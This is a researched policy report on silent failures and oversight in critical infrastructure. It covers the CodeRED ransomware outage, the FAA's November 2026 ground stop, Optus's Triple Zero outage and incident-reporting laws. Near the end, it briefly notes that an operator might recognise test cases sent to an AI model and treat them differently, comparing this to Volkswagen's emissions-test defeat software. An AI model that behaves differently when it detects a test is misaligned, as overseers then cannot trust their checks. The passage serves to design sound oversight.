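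Every stage also takes time. The badly treated water might reach the first houses after three hours. If the company takes 30 minutes to detect the problem, 90 to decide whether to issue a warning and 15 to send it, and most people take another 60 to read it, the warning is 15 minutes late even though every stage succeeded. The decision is the easiest stage to shorten, because managers can agree in advance on the chlorine level at which the person on shift may issue the warning alone.

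### The loss of CodeRED

In November 2025 many American communities lost the use of CodeRED, a Crisis24 system that let police forces and local governments send urgent messages to residents who had signed up. A ransomware gang claims to have entered its systems on 1 November and encrypted them on 10 November, according to CPO Magazine. Customers lost access that day. The police in Great Falls, Montana, discovered the problem while preparing a scheduled test alert, according to BeyondMachines' *Nationwide CodeRED emergency alert system Compromised by ransomware gang*.

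Many authorities seemed to have a second channel in the federal Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which carries warnings to mobile phones and broadcasters, but some of them reached it through CodeRED's software. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) told residents on 13 November that IPAWS was disconnecting authorities that used CodeRED to send alerts, as a precaution. Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), from Minnesota, said that this limited agencies' ability to send warnings quickly. The county fell back on its website and the Facebook pages of the sheriff and the emergency managers, where residents would see a warning only if they checked. Disconnecting a compromised system that could have sent false alerts was probably reasonable, but it meant that one attack closed both channels.

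Crisis24 permanently shut down the old platform. CyberScoop reported that dozens of agencies and jurisdictions were without it for about two weeks. BeyondMachines puts the number of affected communities at over 10,000, but that figure may include all customers, not just those known to have had trouble.

The replacement created a problem that was harder to notice. Crisis24 rebuilt the service from outdated backups, and recent accounts were lost, according to TechRadar's *Emergency alert systems across US disrupted following OnSolve CodeRED cyberattack*. The City of Cambridge (2025) told residents that the new platform had imported their contact details but not their passwords. Someone who had signed up shortly before the attack, in a place that lost recent records, could go on believing they were registered until they missed an alert.

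### Acknowledgements, tests and second channels

An acknowledgement is a reply confirming that a message arrived. It lets the sender treat a missing reply as an alarm, like a missing heartbeat. If each of the water company's on-call engineers has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, and the system calls the next engineer whenever one doesn't answer, three engineers give a 99.2% chance of an answer within 15 minutes. The chance is lower if all three use a mobile network that has failed. The reply should come from a person, because a phone can send an automatic delivery receipt when nobody has read the message.

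The public cannot reply to broadcast alerts, so the company could ask 100 volunteer households to confirm each monthly test. If 80 confirmed, the true confirmation rate for households like theirs would probably be between about 72% and 88%. Volunteers are likely to be more attentive than their neighbours, so the estimate would be too high for the general public, but a sudden fall to 50 confirmations would still show that something had broken.

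Regular tests reveal hidden faults in an alert channel, as proof tests do in a safety valve. With monthly tests, a break that produces no other sign goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. The company should announce each test beforehand by some other means, such as a note on the water bill. Residents who have dropped off the list will then know to expect a message and can report that it didn't arrive.

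A second channel helps most when it fails independently of the first. In the example, transmission and receipt together succeed for 72% of households (0.90 × 0.80). Adding an equally reliable, independent channel would raise this to 92%, and the share of households warned from 62% to 79%. After the CodeRED attack, a security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine recommended IPAWS, local radio, sirens and prepared social media posts as alternatives, along with drills for losing the alert system. IPAWS would have helped only the towns that could reach it without CodeRED. A town can prepare for losing its supplier by keeping a login with another one, or by arranging for a neighbouring authority to send alerts on its behalf.

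The response that follows a warning needs practice too. Spain's competition regulator has warned that the process for restoring the grid after a blackout has never been fully tested (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). ENTSO-E's panel wants power stations to rehearse starting without outside electricity, preferably every three years (T&D World, *The Iberian Outage*, 2026). Public alert systems need testing far more often because lists of residents' phone numbers go out of date much faster.

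## What overseers can see and when operators must report

Overseers need warnings too, and they usually have to get them from the organisation they supervise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was in this position on 13 November 2026, when its radar and radio data became unreliable across much of the United States. The FAA operates air traffic control but oversees the network that carries the data, which a contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates. The equipment was conventional, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said the agency's new AI tool played no role.

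### A router in Arkansas

That morning an L3Harris engineer replaced a decades-old router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Older equipment on the network soon received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Data became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern. Some radar and radio channels kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026).

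L3Harris had already tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports how Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, described the second attempt to a House committee. The engineer had trouble configuring the router because the main fibre-optic line had an undetected fault. The engineer "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line. If the fibre was already faulty in October, testing it after the first attempt could have revealed the fault three weeks earlier.

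The organisations involved give different explanations:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford | It was a bad installation on a faulty line, and it exposed a flaw in the network's design. |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and did not monitor the network adequately. |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse. |
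| Cisco, whose routers the traffic overwhelmed | L3Harris put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, where they did not belong, and was slow to detect the instability. |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the new router's maker | The router did what the contractor had configured it to do. |

Cisco's and HPE's positions come from Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* article. Each of the five has a reason to blame someone else, but most of the explanations are compatible. L3Harris's explanation is the hardest to accept as it stands, because WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 devices of the same model were already running. But those 68 may never have been exposed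 to a faulty fibre line combined with a copper backup. Technicians have since switched off the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar routers, presumably because they could have the same fault.

Bedford's point about the design also matters, since one remote radio site should not be able to disturb 17 control centres. Duffy told senators the department had expected the work to have little or no effect on the national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. That was why the work was allowed on a busy Friday.

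The repair has also caused confusion. L3Harris said it had asked the router manufacturer to modify its software, but HPE said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). L3Harris probably asked Cisco, as the *Wall Street Journal* article reports.

### What the FAA could see

The FAA technicians' union said FAA staff could see only the two ends of the link. From there, staff can tell that data is late or missing, but not what is happening to it on the way. The FAA at first named two possible sources of the traffic, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. An FAA employee helped identify El Dorado, but not until hours after the trouble began. Cisco's report says L3Harris's slow detection prolonged the failure, so it may have been silent to the network's own operator for a time, though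 no published account says how long.

The FAA also knew little about the work itself. *Sources dispute FAA's account of oversight before nationwide ground stop*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, describes a March 2025 FAA memo that lets contractors carry out maintenance without the agency's approval. They now send notifications instead of requests. A liaison officer still assesses each job, but CNN's sources said a handful of liaisons handle thousands of notifications. L3Harris gave notice of the El Dorado job four days ahead.

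Bedford said publicly that an FAA technician had monitored the engineer. The union said the technician's orders were only to let the engineer into the building. After CNN published its report, an FAA spokeswoman agreed that the escort is not present during such work, because the equipment belongs to L3Harris. The agency denies that the memo reduced oversight and says it only changed the priority of the work.

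A former FAA technician told CNN that before leaving a site, agency staff would phone the controllers who used the equipment and ask whether everything looked good. Such a call is an end-to-end test that takes little effort. It is not clear whether the L3Harris engineer made one, but one of CNN's sources said the engineer left unaware that anything was wrong.

The FAA and L3Harris also disagree about the network's logs from that day. "I can't get the logs because they own it," Duffy told senators. L3Harris says FAA officials have had full access to them at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if officials were able to read the logs there but had no copy.

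The FAA had reason to secure better access long before. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic, and an FAA report found that the system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had failed. After a five-hour stoppage at the two main Dallas airports in September 2025, the FAA said L3Harris had not made sure backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year, so the agency should have had the bargaining power to demand a live copy of the network's measurements.

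Duffy has conceded that his department's oversight was "not to the level we should have", as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. On 2 December he asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and to audit the FAA's supervision of the company.

A utility that rents an AI model also sees only its question and the model's answer. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, no customer could have seen which servers had handled a request. A contract can narrow this gap by entitling the customer to a record of which model version and settings produced each answer, and to a copy of the relevant logs within a fixed time after an incident.

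### Reporting duties in December 2026

Where an overseer cannot look for itself, the law can require the operator to tell it. These are some of the main rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems | A significant incident, accidental or malicious, at an operator in a listed sector such as energy, transport, water or health | Early warning 24 hours after becoming aware, fuller notice after 72 hours, final report a month after that | National cybersecurity team or authority | In effect through national laws, some of which came late |
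| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware | National market surveillance authority | For AI used in critical infrastructure, expected from 2 December 2027 |
| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing the incident occurred, 24 hours after paying | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Not in effect |
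| US: FCC outage rules | An outage that could affect 911 call centres | 30 minutes after discovery for the call centres, 2 hours for the FCC (longer for some internet telephone services) | Affected call centres and the FCC | In effect |
| Australia: telephone outage rules | A major or significant local outage | In real time, with no fixed number of hours | The regulator, ACMA, and the emergency services | In effect since November 2025 |

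Governments amend such rules often, so the adopted texts behind the NIS2, AI Act and telephone deadlines may since have changed in detail.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. The sections of the Act that define those systems and set their requirements will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the original date was 2 August 2026, and that an amendment postponed it only days beforehand. On the most natural reading, suppliers of AI for power grids and waterworks have no duty to report under Article 73 until 2 December 2027.

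Even after that date there will be gaps. A system already in service will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly, so a pump-control model installed in 2026 could stay outside the reporting rule for years. The word "irreversible" could also exclude many disruptions. If an AI system had caused the November ground stop, its supplier could have argued that the disruption was not irreversible because it was over by the evening. Death or serious harm to health also triggers a report, with a longer deadline. The reports also need an authority to receive them. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up their market surveillance authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but Legal 500 mentions delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the postponement.

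In the United States, Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its duties do not begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed several target dates and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

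CIRCIA also covers only events that put information or systems at risk "without lawful authority". A contractor who misconfigures a router is authorized to work on it, so CIRCIA would apparently not have covered the FAA failure. The same appears true of Microsoft's gateway defect and CrowdStrike's faulty update. NIS2 is broader because its definition of an incident includes accidents.

### When does the clock start?

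Every fixed deadline in the table, except the one for ransom payments, starts when the company discovers the incident, becomes aware of it or has reason to believe it has occurred. A failure that nobody has noticed does not trigger any of these deadlines, which weakens supporters' argument that mandatory reporting brings hidden failures into the open.

If a failure stays silent for a time S and the law then gives the operator a time D to report it, the regulator may not hear of it until S + D after it began. Shortening D does little when S is long. In Bajaj's collection of AI incidents, the median time to detect an evaluation failure was 30 days. With a 24-hour deadline, the regulator would learn of a failure that took this long to detect by day 31. Halving the deadline would bring the report forward by 12 hours, less than 2% of the total time.

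It can also be hard to say when a company became aware. Suppose Australia had applied a two-hour deadline to Optus on 18 September 2025, when a network upgrade cut off emergency calls for 14 hours:

| What counts as awareness | Time | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Optus opens a ticket with its contractor | 12:47 a.m. | 2:47 a.m. |
| A customer tells a call centre that Triple Zero is not working | 10:13 a.m. | 12:13 p.m. |
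| Optus declares a major incident | 1:51 p.m. | 3:51 p.m. |

Emergency calls were working again at 2:34 p.m., so on the last reading the report could have arrived after the repair. A regulator could require companies to treat a credible customer report as awareness of a failure. This would help only with failures that customers can recognise, and companies would need to train call centre staff to pass such reports on.

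A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a failure also favours companies that don't monitor for failures. Suppose two companies each have 20 reportable failures a year. One has good monitoring and notices and reports 18, while the other notices and reports only 5. If the regulator inspects whichever company reports more, it will inspect the wrong one. If it fines companies for each failure they report, the company with better monitoring will pay more.

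Mandatory reporting can still uncover silent failures indirectly. The FCC's investigation of the April 2014 911 outage alerted officials in California who had not known about it. A report from one operator can also alert others with the same latent fault, such as a clock about to show the wrong date. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, made the same argument for reporting cyberattacks: "one organization's detection is another's protection". Such warnings still depend on one operator detecting the problem first.

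### What Australian oversight missed

Australia's telecommunications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to the Federal Court on 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the outage. It alleges 1,005 breaches of the emergency-call rules, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus* (2026). The theoretical maximum is about A$251 million, but the court would decide the actual amount. Optus has said only that it is reviewing the claims and will respond in due course.

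ACMA alleges that Optus breached its duties to give customers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where the service answers them, as iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* reports. A company can breach these duties without knowing it, so they avoid the main weakness of a reporting deadline. Optus would gain no legal advantage by noticing a failure later, and every extra hour could mean more breaches.

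However, the threat of penalties had not prevented the outage. Optus companies paid more than A$12 million over failed emergency calls in a national outage in November 2023, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). Emergency calls failed again less than two years after that outage. One repetition does not prove that fines are useless, and the possible penalty is now about 20 times as large, but a company cannot learn from a fine for lost calls which monitors it is missing.

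A Senate committee published the final report of its Triple Zero inquiry on 21 September 2026, after examining eight failures that occurred between 2018 and July 2026. The report made 11 recommendations. According to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*, the committee criticised ACMA for taking too long to report, having weak powers to gather information, and investigating matters of great public interest without enough transparency. The committee also called for an independent inquiry into ACMA's role. Parliament decides what powers a regulator has, so some of this criticism applies to Parliament.

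The triple zero rules were out of date. Communications Minister Anika Wells said they had been designed for fixed lines, whereas 85% of emergency calls now come from mobile phones (iTnews, *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation*, 2026). In April 2024, a review of the 2023 outage recommended re-examining the legislation, but the government did not announce that it would do so until February 2026, five months after the second major Optus outage.

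The committee's most prominent proposal is a new public body to answer Triple Zero calls in place of Telstra. This would probably not have revealed the Optus failure, because the calls never reached Telstra, and a public body with the same national count would have seen the same small dip. Coalition senator Sarah Henderson objects that more bureaucracy will not fix the underlying infrastructure, according to 4BC's *Bureaucracy won't save lives* (2026), and the Optus case supports this objection. A public body might be better placed than a competitor like Telstra to demand detailed data from every network, but the government could give ACMA that power without moving the call centres.

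Two other proposals address the problem more directly. Minimum standards for reliability and performance would require somebody to measure performance. Compulsory roaming, which lets customers use another network when their own is down, would limit the harm from some failures even if nobody had noticed them. VietnamPlus' *Australia đề xuất tước quyền vận hành cuộc gọi khẩn cấp* reports that Labor members of the committee were cautious about roaming because it already exists for Triple Zero calls. In September 2025, roaming worked for only 66 of the 605 callers.

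### Finding out without waiting for a report

To learn of silent failures sooner, an overseer needs evidence that does not depend on the operator noticing them first. No study seems to have compared the possible methods by how long failures stayed silent before and after each was introduced, so the case for each rests mainly on past incidents and simple arithmetic.

A regulator could take data directly from the operator's systems. If ACMA had received hourly counts of emergency calls attempted and connected through each Optus gateway, a simple alarm rule could have detected the loss within an hour or two, provided the counts included calls that failed early. But a direct feed repeats any error in the operator's measurements, such as the reading from a stuck sensor.

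The regulator would also need staff to respond at any hour, and operators may watch less carefully if they think somebody else is watching. A database with live information on every grid and telephone network would be valuable to an attacker, though sending totals instead of technical details, over a one-way link, would reduce the risk. These drawbacks make direct feeds more suitable for a few dozen large operators than for every waterworks.

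Duffy has suggested that the FAA hire a company such as AT&T, Lumen or Verizon to help monitor the network, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. An outside company could bring expertise that Duffy says the agency finds hard to recruit. But it would need the access that the FAA says it lacks, and the FAA would have one more contractor to supervise. If the company also supplied lines for the network, it would partly be checking its own work.

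A regulator can place test calls without access to the operator's systems. Suppose ACMA had placed 200 test emergency calls a day, spread across networks and regions as real ones are. About 3% of the country's emergency calls depended on the gateway that failed (605 of some 18,700 in 14 hours), so about six test calls a day would have depended on it. Three quarters of those would have failed, the first after about five hours on average. A few repeat calls from the same place could then have confirmed the problem. The 200 test calls would add less than 1% to the calls Telstra answers each day.

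A regulator could test an AI model by sending it cases with known answers through the same route as real ones. The operator must not be able to recognise the tests, because it could then treat them differently. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

Complaints cost even less to collect, and they come from people with no reason to protect the operator. Five customers told Optus about the failure while it was happening, but ACMA had no access to those calls. A rule could require companies to send the regulator an hourly count of complaints that mention emergency calls. But complaints cannot reveal harm that users do not notice, and they are a poor guide to slow changes in AI models.

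Staff sometimes know what an overseer does not. In the FAA case, the agency corrected its public account of who had watched the engineer only after technicians' representatives and unnamed sources contradicted it. Aviation staff have long had a formal way to report safety problems, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. NASA removes names from the reports, so staff can describe a near miss without exposing themselves or a colleague.

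A similar channel for infrastructure might have revealed earlier concerns about contractors working unsupervised. It would have helped less on the night of the Optus outage, because engineers who thought the readings were a normal effect of the upgrade had nothing to report.

Requiring more reports can make a serious one easier to miss. CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If each filed one unnecessary precautionary report a year, CISA would receive about 870 a day, and reading them at 20 minutes each would occupy 36 people full time. Many public comments on the proposal asked for lighter reporting, clearer definitions and less overlap with other rules. The proposal would also require covered organisations to keep records of reported incidents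 for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and CISA would be able to subpoena information. In a dispute like the one over L3Harris's logs, those two provisions could be more useful than the deadline, but they too would apply only to incidents that count as cyberattacks.

A duty to monitor addresses silent failure directly. American grid operators already have to monitor their own alarm software, and the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. But a company may be able to satisfy such duties with documents alone.

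A regulator can avoid this by specifying the result. It could require a telephone company to detect the loss of half the emergency calls through any one gateway within an hour, at any time of day, and to prove it twice a year by simulating such a loss without warning the staff on shift. The company would have to add test calls at night and decide in advance which losses to look for, which would be easier if the regulator shared what other companies had reported. Small companies would need simpler standards or shared monitoring.
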